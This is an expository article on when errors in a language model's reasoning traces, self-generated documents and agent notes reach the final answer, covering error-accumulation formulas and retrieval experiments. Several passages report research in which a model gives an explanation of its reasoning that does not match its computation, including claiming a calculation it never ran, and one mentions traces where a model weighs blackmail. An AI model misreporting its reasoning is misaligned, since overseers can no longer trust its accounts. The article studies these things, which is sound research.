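# When Errors in a Language Model's Intermediate Text Reach the Final Answer and When They Do Not

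## What intermediate context is and what it means for an error in it to matter

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, given everything written so far. Many systems have the model write text before its final output and then read it back. This text is called *intermediate context*, and it can be a background document, a chain of reasoning steps, or a file of notes. It often contains mistakes, but only some of them affect the final answer. A person who spots a mistake therefore cannot tell from that alone whether to distrust the answer, and a developer who grades the text has to decide how heavily to penalize the mistake.

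### How a model comes to read its own text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program around it picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In the book's example, the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is appended, "Darwin" becomes the most likely second one. At each step the model computes $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of token $i$ given all the tokens before it. The formula is the same whether a person or the model wrote those earlier tokens.

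If the program had drawn "Thomas" instead of "Charles", the next round would have calculated what tends to follow "Thomas", and "Huxley" might well have been more likely than "Darwin". Each round adds one token to the input, as Raschka explains in a short guide to text generation, and the loop never removes any. A model can retract an earlier sentence in a later one, but the earlier sentence stays in the input.

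Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so only a limited number of operations can follow one another in a single pass. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, a model gets past this limit by producing a token and feeding it back in, which starts a new pass that can build on the last one. The written tokens carry information between passes, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes them as a form of working memory that sufficiently long chains of reasoning cannot do without. When a problem requires such a chain, an error in the text is an error in the memory that the rest of the computation uses, but this need not be so when the problem is easy enough for a single pass.

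### Documents, traces and notes

Intermediate context turns up in three main settings. One is the *generate-then-read* pipeline, which Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, proposed as an alternative to looking passages up in Wikipedia. A first prompt asks the model for a background document that would help to answer a question. A second prompt hands the document back, together with the question, and tells the model to refer to the passage. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and possible documents $d_i$,

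$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_i p(a \mid d_i, q)\, p(d_i \mid q).$$

The probability of an answer is the sum, over every document the model might write, of the answer's probability given that document, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Summing over all possible documents is infeasible, so the basic version of Yu and colleagues' method uses a single document as an approximation of the most likely one. If that document contains a mistake, there are no other documents to offset it.

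In the second setting, the model writes a *trace*, the reasoning steps that come before an answer, often called a "chain of thought". A prompt can get the model to write a trace by giving it a few worked examples to imitate or by telling it to think step by step. A *reasoning model* is trained to write long traces before answering, usually by reinforcement learning. This training rewards some outputs, typically those with correct answers, which makes similar outputs more likely.

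Agents are the third setting. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, such as file editors or web search, and it may run for hours. Its accumulated text can outgrow its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes two common remedies. The agent can keep notes in a file outside the window and consult them later, or the model can summarise its history when the window is nearly full and start afresh from the summary. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude plays a Pokémon game over thousands of steps and keeps tallies, such as how many of ten planned levels a creature has gained. If Claude has recorded eight levels when the creature has gained only six, it will stop training too early unless something on the screen reveals the error.

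*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes agent memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading. What the agent reads from memory affects its action, and the action and its result affect what goes into memory next, so one bad entry can affect many later steps. A related concern is *self-conditioning*, in which a model's error rate rises when its context already contains its own errors.

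### Propagating and washing out

Suppose someone asks a generate-then-read system for the capital of Australia. The model writes a paragraph that names Canberra as the capital but gives the wrong year for the city's founding. Then it reads the paragraph and answers "Canberra". The error has *washed out*, meaning that it was in the intermediate context but the final output is still correct. Now suppose the paragraph names Sydney as the capital, and the model reads it and answers "Sydney". This error has *propagated*, meaning that it made the final output wrong.

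Whether an error propagates depends on the question as well as on the false sentence. If a user asks the same system what year Canberra was founded, the wrong date, which was harmless before, is the error that propagates. Even when its own document contains the Sydney paragraph, a model that saw the right answer many times in training may still answer "Canberra" to the original question.

A short sum shows the possibilities more exactly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The longest side is $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = \sqrt{169} = 13$ cm, and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Let the trace give the longest side as 16 cm. It might then continue in any of these ways:

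| Next line of the trace | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|
| "The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 16." | 33 cm | propagation |
| "Adding the longest side, 13, to the other two gives the perimeter." | 30 cm | silent bypass |
| "Wait, the square root of 169 is 13, not 16." | 30 cm | self-correction |

An error can wash out through *silent bypass*, where the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error, or through *self-correction*, where the model states that the earlier text was wrong and repairs it. Jia and Mu (2026) sort their experimental results into the same three categories in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) earlier distinguished recoveries that mention the error from recoveries that do not.

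The silent bypass in the table is an illustration, not evidence that such bypasses are common. Barez and colleagues say earlier work had documented the pattern, but an appendix to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a search for silently corrected mistakes that found them only in cases of likely dataset contamination, where the question had probably appeared in the model's training data.

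Real traces are also harder to classify than the cases in the table. A trace that reads "5 + 12 + 16 = 30" might come from a model that had the right total all along, or from one that followed the wrong value and then made a second error that cancelled the first. We can't tell which from the text alone. A wrong answer after a wrong step doesn't prove that the error propagated either, because something else may have gone wrong later.

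Washing out covers two different situations: the founding date could never have changed the name of the capital, whereas the 16 would have changed the perimeter if the model had followed it. Only the second kind of case is evidence about a model's ability to recover, so *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* checked by hand that each error in its experiments would have altered the answer if carried through. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which examines errors in traces with correct answers, draws a finer division. Some errors sit in an exploratory branch, or the model repairs them before concluding. Others concern side claims or are arithmetic slips too small to change the conclusion. The rest are failures in the main argument, where the model reaches the right answer by luck.

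### Truth, dependence and description

Three questions about a trace are easy to confuse: whether its steps are true, whether the answer depends on them, and whether they describe the computation inside the model.

*Trace validity* means whether the steps in a trace form a correct derivation, judged separately from the answer. A person can judge it by working through the steps, and so can a *grading model*, a language model that scores another model's output. Neither needs access to the internals of the model that wrote the trace.

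To test whether an answer depends on a step, one can change the step and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues argue that an assertion was irrelevant to the answer if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer the same. An answer can also depend on a trace as a whole without depending on the steps in the way a reader would expect. When He and colleagues erased the traces of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but shuffling the sentences of the traces did not lower it. To get from a finished trace to an answer, the models plainly needed the content of the trace but not the order of its sentences, although order is much of what makes a list of statements an argument.

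Checking whether a model's text describes its actual computation requires looking inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports doing this with Claude. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Every step of that explanation is true, and it gives the right result, but it describes a different calculation. In a harder case, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it.

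Conversely, a model can, at least in principle, reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately, so Barez and colleagues do not strictly require correct steps for a description to be faithful. Text can also contribute to a model's computation without describing anything. According to He and colleagues, their proofs about what a model loses without its trace hold even if the trace is neither faithful nor readable to a person.

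Propagation and washing out mainly concern whether the final answer depends on the intermediate text. Silent bypass also shows that the text is an incomplete description of the model's computation. Following the written steps literally would give 33, so the answer of 30 must come partly from a computation that the text leaves out. Propagation shows that the model used the wrong value but not how, so it doesn't establish that the text describes the computation completely.

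Papers add to the confusion by using "faithful" in more than one sense. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tests whether traces reflect a model's internal reasoning, and it instructs its grading model to keep faithfulness separate from the correctness of the steps. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied source text, counts a step as unfaithful if it departs from that source. A step that uses a remembered fact instead of the source is therefore unfaithful even if the fact is right. Rates of unfaithfulness from the two benchmarks are not interchangeable.

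### Planted and natural errors

A *planted error* is one that experimenters insert into intermediate context, while a *natural error* is one the model makes itself. Most of the precise measurements come from planted errors, because experimenters know where the error is and can compare runs with and without it.

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. Planting errors also makes it possible to separate these two explanations, which are mixed together in natural errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own text, it has the knowledge to fix it.

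Natural errors, however, tend to fall where the model is weak. The model can probably still work out the square root of 169 if an experimenter typed the 16 into the trace, but perhaps not if it wrote the 16 itself. Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, presenting each one as if the user had made it. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how well models recover in ordinary use.

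Planted text can also fit poorly with the text around it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into traces in which a model was deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced at that point in the trace. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon overwrote them. Because these traces were about decisions, it is a guess that wrong facts and wrong sums behave the same way.

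Both effects would lead planted errors to understate how often a wrong step propagates. The choice of target has the opposite effect, because experimenters usually aim at steps that matter, while natural errors also occur in side remarks and abandoned attempts, where they can do little damage. Some planted errors are also more emphatic than anything a model would write. Jia and Mu, whose insertions include flat assertions of a wrong answer, state that no model produces such lines spontaneously. No single correction factor converts the propagation rate for planted errors into the rate for natural ones.

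Evidence about which errors matter comes from several kinds of research. Some researchers use mathematical models to derive how errors should accumulate under stated assumptions. Others plant errors in documents and traces in controlled experiments, or collect the errors that language models make unprompted. Training studies measure what models learn from wrong steps, and records of agents at work let researchers trace errors through long histories and stored notes. Researchers have also tested how much human readers and grading models can learn from the written steps.

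## Mathematical models of how errors accumulate

The simplest mathematical model of errors in generated text assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in March 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and repeated it a year later in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). Autoregressive models generate text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

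The same sum works for reasoning steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets $t$ steps in a row right with probability $p^t$. At 99 percent per step, $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so only about 37 percent of hundred-step traces would be free of errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the horizon $H$, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives

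$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, the horizon is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging, because a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy makes the feasible task ten times as long. The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* is gloomier, arguing that halving the error rate would be a great feat but would only double the length. Both results follow from the formula, since $H$ is roughly $0.69/e$ when $e$ is small. Error rates can become very small. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80 percent accuracy, which corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

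$p^t$ is the probability that a trace contains no error. It is also the probability of a right answer only if every error reaches the final answer. According to Sinha and colleagues, the formula assumes that the error rate is constant and independent of what came before, and that the model never corrects itself. By September 2025, LeCun's slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. That wording leaves out the assumption that the model never corrects itself, which is separate because a model can still correct errors that occur independently.

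### Errors that the model can repair

In the comments on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern objected that a model reasoning in text can write a wrong answer, revise it and end up right. The probability of error then rises and later falls, whereas under $(1-e)^n$ it can only rise.

A chain with two states makes the objection precise. After each step, the reasoning is either correct or wrong. A correct state turns wrong with probability $e$, and a wrong state returns to correct with probability $r$, the repair rate. If $x_t$ is the probability of being correct after $t$ steps, then

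$$x_{t+1} = (1-e)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t).$$

In the long run $x$ stops changing. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t = x$ gives $ex = r(1-x)$, and so

$$x = \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

With $e = 0.02$ and $r = 0.10$, an error occurs on average after every 50 correct steps and lasts about 10 steps, so the reasoning is correct 50 out of 60 steps, or 83 percent of the time, however long the trace. Without repair, the chance that the reasoning is still correct after 100 steps would be $0.98^{100}$, or 13 percent.

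In the chain, 13 percent is also the share of hundred-step traces with no error at all. The other 70 percentage points of success come from traces that had at least one error and recovered. Rejecting every trace that contains an error would therefore discard more than four fifths of the right answers. The repair rate includes silent bypass as well as self-correction, because the chain tracks only whether the reasoning has recovered, not whether the recovery appears in the text.

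Some recent theory still rules out repair. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a generated text and a correct one, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces it. This assumption is reasonable if distance is the number of mismatched tokens, since generation never deletes tokens, but it fits poorly if distance depends on the final answer. For example, a trace that gives the longest side of the triangle as 16 cm gets closer to the right perimeter when it adds "Wait, the square root of 169 is 13".

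The long-run figure of 83 percent, however, assumes that every error can be repaired. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover by reasoning better. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state for irreversible failure. In its example, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03 per step, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05 per step. Raising the repair rate from 0 to 0.25 lifts the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Survival again decays exponentially, but slowly, because at the higher repair rate only about one contamination in six ends in failure. These parameters are invented, so the result shows only how much repair could matter.

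*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-state chain in a grading model. The grader estimates separate "break" and "repair" probabilities for each step of a trace and multiplies them through to the end. It beat an established grader by an average of 5.6 percent when both guided a search through partial solutions. This is modest support for including repair, because the new grader also learned from final-answer labels in a way the older one did not.

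Another remedy is to check each step before keeping it, but errors still accumulate as in the $p^t$ formula. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that retries each step until a checker accepts it. Retries don't fix wrong steps that the checker accepts. If a share $\alpha$ of accepted steps is wrong and nothing repairs them later, the chance that all $N$ steps are right is at most $(1-\alpha)^N$. To guarantee 95 percent reliability over 100 steps, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.05 percent.

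### Errors that breed errors

Self-conditioning breaks the other assumption, that the error rate stays constant. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues sketch a recurrence in which each earlier error adds to the chance of a new one:

$$q_t \approx q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j.$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is wrong, $q$ is the error rate after a correct history, and $c$ is the strength of the effect. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next gives $q_{t+1} \approx (1+c)\,q_t$, and therefore

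$$q_t \approx q(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.05$, the predicted error rate is 1 percent at the first step, 2.5 percent at the twentieth and 11 percent at the fiftieth. By step 96 it exceeds 100 percent, which is impossible, so the approximation holds only for a small number of steps. Liu and colleagues call the approximation qualitative and did not fit $q$ or $c$ to any data.

This growth does not affect the chance that a trace has no errors. That chance is the product, over all steps, of the probability that a step is right given that every earlier step was right, and the error rate after only correct steps is still 1 percent. Fifty steps are therefore all correct with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 61 percent, whatever the value of $c$. The expected number of errors in those fifty steps does rise, from 0.5 to 2.1, but the additional errors don't matter if the first error already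 guarantees a wrong final answer.

Self-conditioning therefore does harm when recovery is possible, because it makes recovery less likely. In the two-state chain, lowering the repair rate from 0.10 to 0.02 cuts the long-run share of correct states from 83 to 50 percent, even though correct states are no more likely to become incorrect.

An error rate can rise with the step number even if $c$ is not positive, because later steps may be harder or a long context may cause errors whatever it contains. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by varying the share of wrong answers in a history of fixed length, and found self-conditioning in models that answered without a reasoning trace.

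### Errors that matter only in some places

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that all tokens carry the same risk. They divide a text of $n$ tokens into $k$ "key tokens", which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the rest, which the nearby words largely determine. With error rates $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ for the two groups,

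$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Distributing the risk of error unevenly across tokens does not by itself make a flawless text more likely. Suppose a text has 100 tokens with an average error rate of 1 percent. If all share the risk equally, the chance of a flawless text is 36.6 percent. If ten key tokens carry all of it, at 10 percent each, the chance is $0.9^{10}$, or 34.9 percent, and with five key tokens at 20 percent each it is 32.8 percent. Because $\ln(1-x)$ is concave, equal error rates always give the highest chance of a flawless text for a fixed length and average rate.

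The argument therefore holds only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The table gives the chance of a text with no errors for four growth patterns. Each starts with ten key tokens in a text of 100 tokens, with $e_{\text{key}} = 0.1$ and $e_{\text{non}} = 0$.

| Growth of $k$ | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to $n$ | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
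| As the square root of $n$ | 35% | 3.6% | 0.003% |
| As the logarithm of $n$ | 35% | 21% | 12% |
| Fixed at ten | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Arbuzov and colleagues propose the lower three patterns, but the main measurement they cite fits the top row better. They cite a finding that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, a share they describe as "small and stable". If the share is stable, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the decay is exponential. To support a fixed $k$, they cite a system that discards 99 percent of its context while losing less than 1.5 percent in accuracy. That is evidence of how few tokens a model needs to read, but it doesn't establish how many the model has to write correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together, and that they did not fit their decay curves to data.

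They also cite the gains from sampling several traces and taking the most common answer, which added 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems. These gains are also compatible with $p^t$. If 37 percent of traces are right, they all give the same answer, while the wrong ones may be spread over many different answers, so the right answer can still be the most common.

The definition of a key token also depends on how hard the token is to get right, whereas propagation depends on whether an error would change the answer. In the Canberra example, the founding date is a key token, but getting it wrong doesn't change the answer to a question about the capital. The model would be more useful here if $k$ counted the steps on which the answer depends. It would then describe errors that don't affect the answer because they are irrelevant, just as the two-state chain describes errors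 that don't affect it because the language model recovers.

### The snowball bound

Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, use information theory to derive a minimum error rate. They treat each written step as an imperfect record of a hidden reasoning step inside the model. Let $u_i$ be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about hidden step $i$ after someone has read written step $i$. "Snowball errors" is their name for the running total of this lost information. Fano's inequality, a standard result, sets a floor on how often a guess must be wrong when uncertainty remains, and it leads to the bound

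$$P(\text{error at step } l) \;\ge\; \frac{\bar u_{<l} - h_l}{\log_2(m_l - 1)}.$$

Here $\bar u_{<l}$ is the average of $u_i$ over the steps before $l$, $m_l$ is the number of possible hidden steps, and $h_l$ is a correction of at most one bit. With 17 possible hidden steps and an average loss of 2 bits, the error probability is at least $(2-1)/4$, or 25 percent.

The bound depends on the average loss per step, so it stays flat as the trace gets longer if every step loses the same amount. It rises only if later steps lose more than earlier ones. The derivation comes close to assuming this, because it assumes that written steps carry less information about their hidden steps as the trace goes on. The loss could still shrink if the hidden steps became more predictable, so the derivation also needs that not to happen. The theorem therefore largely assumes that errors grow with length.

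"Error" here also has the unusual meaning of a failure to reconstruct the hidden step from the written one, so a model that reasons correctly but writes vaguely would have a high error. The bound concerns how well a trace describes the model's computation and has no term for whether the final answer is right.

As a check, the researchers ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The estimated information that each token shared with the reference answer fell almost exponentially as responses got longer. But long responses tend to come from hard questions, so comparing responses gives only weak evidence about how early and late steps differ within one trace, although the paper also breaks the results down by difficulty. The researchers then assume, for convenience, that the chance of a correct step falls in proportion to $\exp(-l)$, which would make each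 step past a certain point 2.7 times less likely to be right than the one before. This assumption is very hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 2,176 additions.

### Bounds from imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, and researchers in that field studied compounding errors long before the debate about language models. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the actions are tokens. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the program's actions determine the situations it faces next, so a mistake can lead it into situations absent from the recordings. If the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step, their bound on the total loss over $T$ steps grows as $\epsilon T^2$.

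*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the bound is quadratic because the imitator cannot recover from a mistake. If it makes its first mistake at step $t$, it loses all the remaining steps. With a chance of a mistake at each step of $\epsilon = 0.001$, the expected loss is 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps. The quadratic bound, like $p^t$, describes a worst case without recovery.

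Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that error need not grow with sequence length. They assume that the total reward for a sequence has a fixed maximum and that some model in the class being trained matches the expert exactly. Training with the logarithmic loss, the usual objective for language models, then gives an error bound that depends on the number of training sequences but not on their length. This result contradicts LeCun's conclusion, though it is consistent with his algebra. Under these conditions, errors must either become rarer per step as sequences lengthen or cluster in a few sequences, so they can't be independent with a fixed rate $e$. If $e$ falls as $1/n$, for example, the chance of a flawless text stays near 37 percent as the text gets longer.

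The guarantee no longer holds if no model in the class matches the source. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that the error of next-token prediction can then grow in proportion to length, even when the class contains a good model. This probably applies to a finite network trained on text from the whole internet, so the theory allows errors to compound but does not show how much they do.

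According to *Contra LeCun*, teaching a model to recover from its mistakes by imitation would require a vast collection of texts in which humans correct that model's mistakes, and such a collection is unlikely ever to exist. Reinforcement learning avoids this requirement because the model produces its own mistakes during training, and the reward favours continuations that still reach the right answer. Bounds for pure imitation are therefore less informative about reasoning models than about earlier models.

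### Measurements that would decide between the models

Accuracy at a single length does little to distinguish between models of error accumulation. A success rate of 35 to 37 percent on 100 steps is consistent with a constant error rate of 1 percent per step and no repair, with ten key steps that each have a 10 percent risk of error, and with a two-state chain with error rate $e = 0.02$ and repair rate $r = 0.01$. At 1,000 steps, the predicted success rate is 0.004 percent for the constant error rate, 35 percent for the key-step model if the number of key steps stays at ten, and 33 percent for the chain.

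To tell the last two apart, researchers would need to plant errors. They would count the positions where an error would change the answer if the model followed it, and repeat the count for traces of different lengths to see how $k$ grows. They could then estimate repair as the share of errors at those positions from which the model recovers. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) defines two suitable measures for a model that reviews a draft. The repair rate is the chance that the final answer is right when the draft was wrong, and the regression rate is the chance that the final answer is wrong when the draft was right. Both are necessary because a model that rewrites everything may introduce as many errors as it repairs.

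Another test is to measure how an error's effect changes with the number of steps after it. In the two-state chain, the gap in accuracy between runs with and without a planted error shrinks by a factor of $1-e-r$ at every step. With $e = 0.02$ and $r = 0.10$, the gap is 28 percentage points after ten steps and 2 after thirty. With no repair, it would be 82 and 55. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar experiment on models that predict how a described situation will develop. The effect of a fabricated fact persisted when each predicted state became the input to the next prediction, but faded when the model reasoned through the intermediate stages without feeding predicted states back in. The repair rate may therefore depend as much on the system around a model as on the model itself.

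The gap might also level off above zero. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, longer reasoning lets a model tolerate larger disturbances in its input, but even infinitely many steps cannot remove their effect entirely.

These models are also hard to fit to ordinary runs because a severe error that the language model soon repairs can look the same as a mild one that lingers. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the relative loss in accuracy equals the severity of an error multiplied by the probability that the context still contains one. A loss of 10 percent could mean a severity of 0.5 with 20 percent of contexts affected, or a severity of 0.2 with 50 percent affected. Experimenters can plant an error and measure its severity at the very next step, before the language model has had much chance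 to repair it.

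## Documents a model writes for itself in search and question answering

How much harm an error in a generated document can do depends on how the system uses the document. Some search systems use it only to look for real documents and then discard it, so a false sentence matters only if it misdirects the search. A generate-then-read system takes its answer from the generated document, so a false sentence can be copied directly into the answer.

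### Documents used only as search queries

A common way to search a collection is to compare *embeddings*. A network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and gives texts on similar subjects similar vectors. The trouble is that a short question often looks little like the passage that answers it. Developers can train an encoder to match the two, but they need many questions paired with relevant passages. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, avoided this need by comparing documents with documents. Their method, HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), has four steps:

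1. A language model reads the question $q$ and writes a passage that answers it. Repeating this with some randomness gives $N$ passages, $d_1$ to $d_N$.
2. An encoder $f$ turns each passage into a vector, and does the same with the question.
3. The system averages all these vectors.
4. The system compares the average with the vector of every real document in the collection and returns the closest matches.

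The averaged vector is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(d_k) + f(q)\right],$$

and the measure of closeness is the inner product. The generated passages play no further part.

Gao and colleagues expected the passages to contain mistakes and asked only that they resemble a relevant document. They argue that the encoder works as a lossy compressor. A vector can't hold every detail of a passage, so it should keep the subject and lose specifics such as a wrong date. The vector for the Canberra paragraph with the wrong founding year should therefore lie close to those of real paragraphs about the city's founding, and one of those will give the right year. The argument is weaker for a paragraph that names Sydney as the capital and then describes the harbour, because the error changes the subject.

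The passages improved retrieval on a set of web-search queries from 2019. Gao and colleagues measured nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. The encoder scored 44.5 with the question alone and 61.3 with HyDE. BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method, scored 50.6. These figures don't isolate the effect of filtering out false details, which would require comparing results for the same passage with and without its errors.

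Results with other language models suggest that the encoder does not filter out every flaw in a passage. With the same encoder, passages from InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) brought the score to 61.3, but passages from FLAN-T5 (11 billion) brought it to only 48.9. When Gao and colleagues switched to an encoder already trained on matching questions and passages, FLAN-T5's passages lowered its score slightly, from 62.1 to 60.2. However, larger models write more relevant passages as well as more accurate ones, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from false details.

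Averaging could also reduce some errors. If each passage contains a different mistake, the mistakes partly cancel, and their combined effect shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. But averaging does not reduce a mistake that the model makes in every passage. Such mistakes may well be common, because Yu and colleagues, who proposed generate-then-read, found that repeated samples from one prompt tend to have similar content.

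Query2doc, a related method from 2023, has no encoder to filter out false details. It joins several copies of the query to one generated document and passes the result to BM25, as described in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025). A wrong name in the document stays in the query as a search term, but the original words count for more because they are repeated. Yoon and colleagues tested the method with five copies of the query on FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia. They measured Recall@5, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first five results. With documents generated by GPT-4o-mini, recall rose from 31.0 to 36.4, and it also rose with the six other models they tried. Generated text can therefore improve a search even when nothing removes its false details.

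### Whether the models already knew the evidence

Yoon and colleagues doubt that the documents are hypothetical. Language models are trained on Wikipedia, so a model that writes a passage about a FEVER claim may be reproducing the evidence the search is supposed to find. Yoon and colleagues call this *knowledge leakage*. If leakage explains the gains, the methods will do worse on new or obscure subjects, where a fact-checker most needs them.

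To test this, they split each generated document into sentences and removed any that merely repeated the claim. They counted a claim as "matched" if GPT-4o-mini judged that the evidence human annotators had chosen for it entailed at least one of the remaining sentences. With HyDE and GPT-4o-mini, 83.5 percent of FEVER claims were matched. The table gives Recall@5 for this combination.

| Search with | All claims | Matched | Unmatched |
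|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 26.8 | not reported | not reported |
| The claim and a generated document | 37.3 | 40.0 | 23.4 |

The generated documents appear to have helped with matched claims and hurt with unmatched ones, which scored 23.4 against a baseline of 26.8. Yoon and colleagues conclude that performance rose, on average, only when the document contained a sentence the evidence supports. But the baseline covers all claims. The model failed to produce the evidence for the unmatched ones, so they probably concern more obscure matters, and a search with the claim alone may do badly on them too.

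The missing figures could change the conclusion. Suppose the claim alone would have scored 23.4 on the unmatched claims, the same as with the generated documents. To score 26.8 overall, it would have needed about 27.5 on the matched claims. So if the claim alone scores about four points lower on unmatched claims than on matched ones, the apparent harm disappears, and if the gap is any larger, the documents helped with both groups.

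Some of the other results also fit the leakage account poorly. For four of the seven models, HyDE's recall on unmatched FEVER claims was above 26.8, the baseline for all claims. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, only 27.6 percent were matched when Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the documents. Recall on the rest was 58.7, compared with a baseline of 55.1 for all claims. Query2doc fits the leakage account better, since its recall on unmatched FEVER claims was below the BM25 baseline with every model, but that baseline also covers all claims, not only unmatched ones. The study shows that models often reproduce the evidence and that searches go better when they do, but it doesn't show whether a document without the evidence does any harm.

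An unmatched document can be accurate but cover a different aspect of the subject from the evidence, and a matched document can contain errors in its other sentences. One unmatched document concerned a claim that deaths in the United States "this year" were in line with the previous five years. The generated text supported the claim at length, although the evidence shows far more deaths in 2020. Its main point is wrong, but it uses many words about American mortality rates, so a search based on it could still find the statistics that refute it.

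In the last stage of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged the claim using the five retrieved documents, without seeing the generated one. On FEVER, HyDE raised recall by 10.5 points but raised the verdicts' macro F1 (which combines precision and recall and averages over the possible verdicts) by only 2.5 points, from 53.1 to 55.6. A misdirected search may likewise lower macro F1 by less than it lowers recall.

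### Answering from the document

Generate-then-read has no real documents to correct a mistake, but it still improved results. Yu and colleagues first tested it by having InstructGPT write one document per question and then answer from it. They scored answers by exact match, which requires an answer to be the same as an accepted one apart from details such as capitals. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the score rose from 20.9 without a document to 28.0 with one. It rose from 18.6 to 24.6 on WebQ, another question set, and from 57.5 to 59.0 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Because the same model wrote and read the documents, they added no outside information, but they helped the model use what it had already learned.

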